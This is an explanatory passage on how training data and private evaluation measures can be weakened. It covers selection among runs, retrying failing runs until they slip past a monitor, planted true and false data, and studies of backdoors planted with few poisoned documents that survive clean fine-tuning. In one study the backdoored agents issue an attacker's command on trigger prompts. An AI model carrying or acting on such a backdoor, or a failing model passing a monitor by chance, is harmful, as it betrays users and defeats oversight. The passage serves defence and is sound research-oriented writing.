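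Developers can also weaken a private measure by using it to choose between runs. Suppose 20 runs are equally good and the measure has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-looking run will score about 3.7 points above the average by luck. Picking one run from 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the measure, and applies far less pressure than thousands of training updates would. But the pressure accumulates with each choice, so the developer should record the choices and keep another measure for the final decision.

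Repeating a run after an alarm creates a similar problem. Suppose every run with certain settings fails, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of failures. A developer who keeps restarting with the same settings has a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one run pass the monitor within 22 attempts, even though that run is no better than the others. The developer should look for the cause of the first alarm, then check the repair with a measure that was not used to find that cause.

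### Planted data

A private measure offers little protection against an outsider who writes some of the training data, because the developer may never think to test for what the outsider planted.

Planted data can even be true. A company could pay people to publish accurate accounts of every fault in a rival's product and none in its own. Each account depends on real events, so it counts as external grounding, but a model that learned from the whole collection would still get a false idea of which product was better.

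Other people plant falsehoods to mislead AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses how to do this. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They write first-person stories that resemble the human material developers want. A filter that accepted all human writing would let such posts into a training set, although the rabies example involved a search summary and does not show that the story entered any model's weights.

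### How few documents are enough

An attacker may need very little text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

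The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Gilestro's formula for fresh data has a similar feature, though the mechanism is different.

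So small an addition would barely change statistics calculated over a whole dataset, and someone reading a sample would probably miss it too. If clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest model's data would contain about 260 million of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the 250 poisoned documents.

Planting more than that seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would affect about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the planted share in their biggest run.

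Anthropic, which took part in the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, notes that the finding might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoned data changes with model size and during training, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

### Whether clean training removes the poison

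The 2025 study did not test whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but there were too few cases to explain the differences.

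*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one answer over another. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, the smallest model chose the planted answer 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean examples cut the difference to 7.4 points, about 40 per cent of the original effect. Larger models kept under 15 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning.

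*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether the effect of poisoned data can last through an agent's whole training and make the finished agent take a harmful action. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reports results from researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. On 92.7 per cent of the trigger prompts, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the command, the rate would be about 8 per cent per attempt. The command never appeared in response to ordinary requests, so tests that used only such requests would have missed the backdoor.

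In this study, larger models were more vulnerable. The two results may be compatible, because fine-tuning can correct a preference that a model always shows, but the fine-tuning data seldom include a backdoor's trigger.

### Fresh data and trusted data

An attacker's text can be as new and as independent of the model as any other outside data. A recent date shows only that a document is new. A developer who rushes to add web pages after an alarm may also have less time than usual to check them.

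Adding sources does not solve the problem if one person controls them. Under the independence rule for counting entropy, 250 posts by one person under 250 names should count as one source, but even good records of origin may not reveal who controlled the accounts.

Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer can inspect the data and the trained model. To use this advantage, the developer could hold new data for a while before training on it and keep an exact copy of all the training data. If someone later discovers a strange behaviour, the developer can search the copy for its source, remove the documents responsible and retrain from a checkpoint made before the model saw them.
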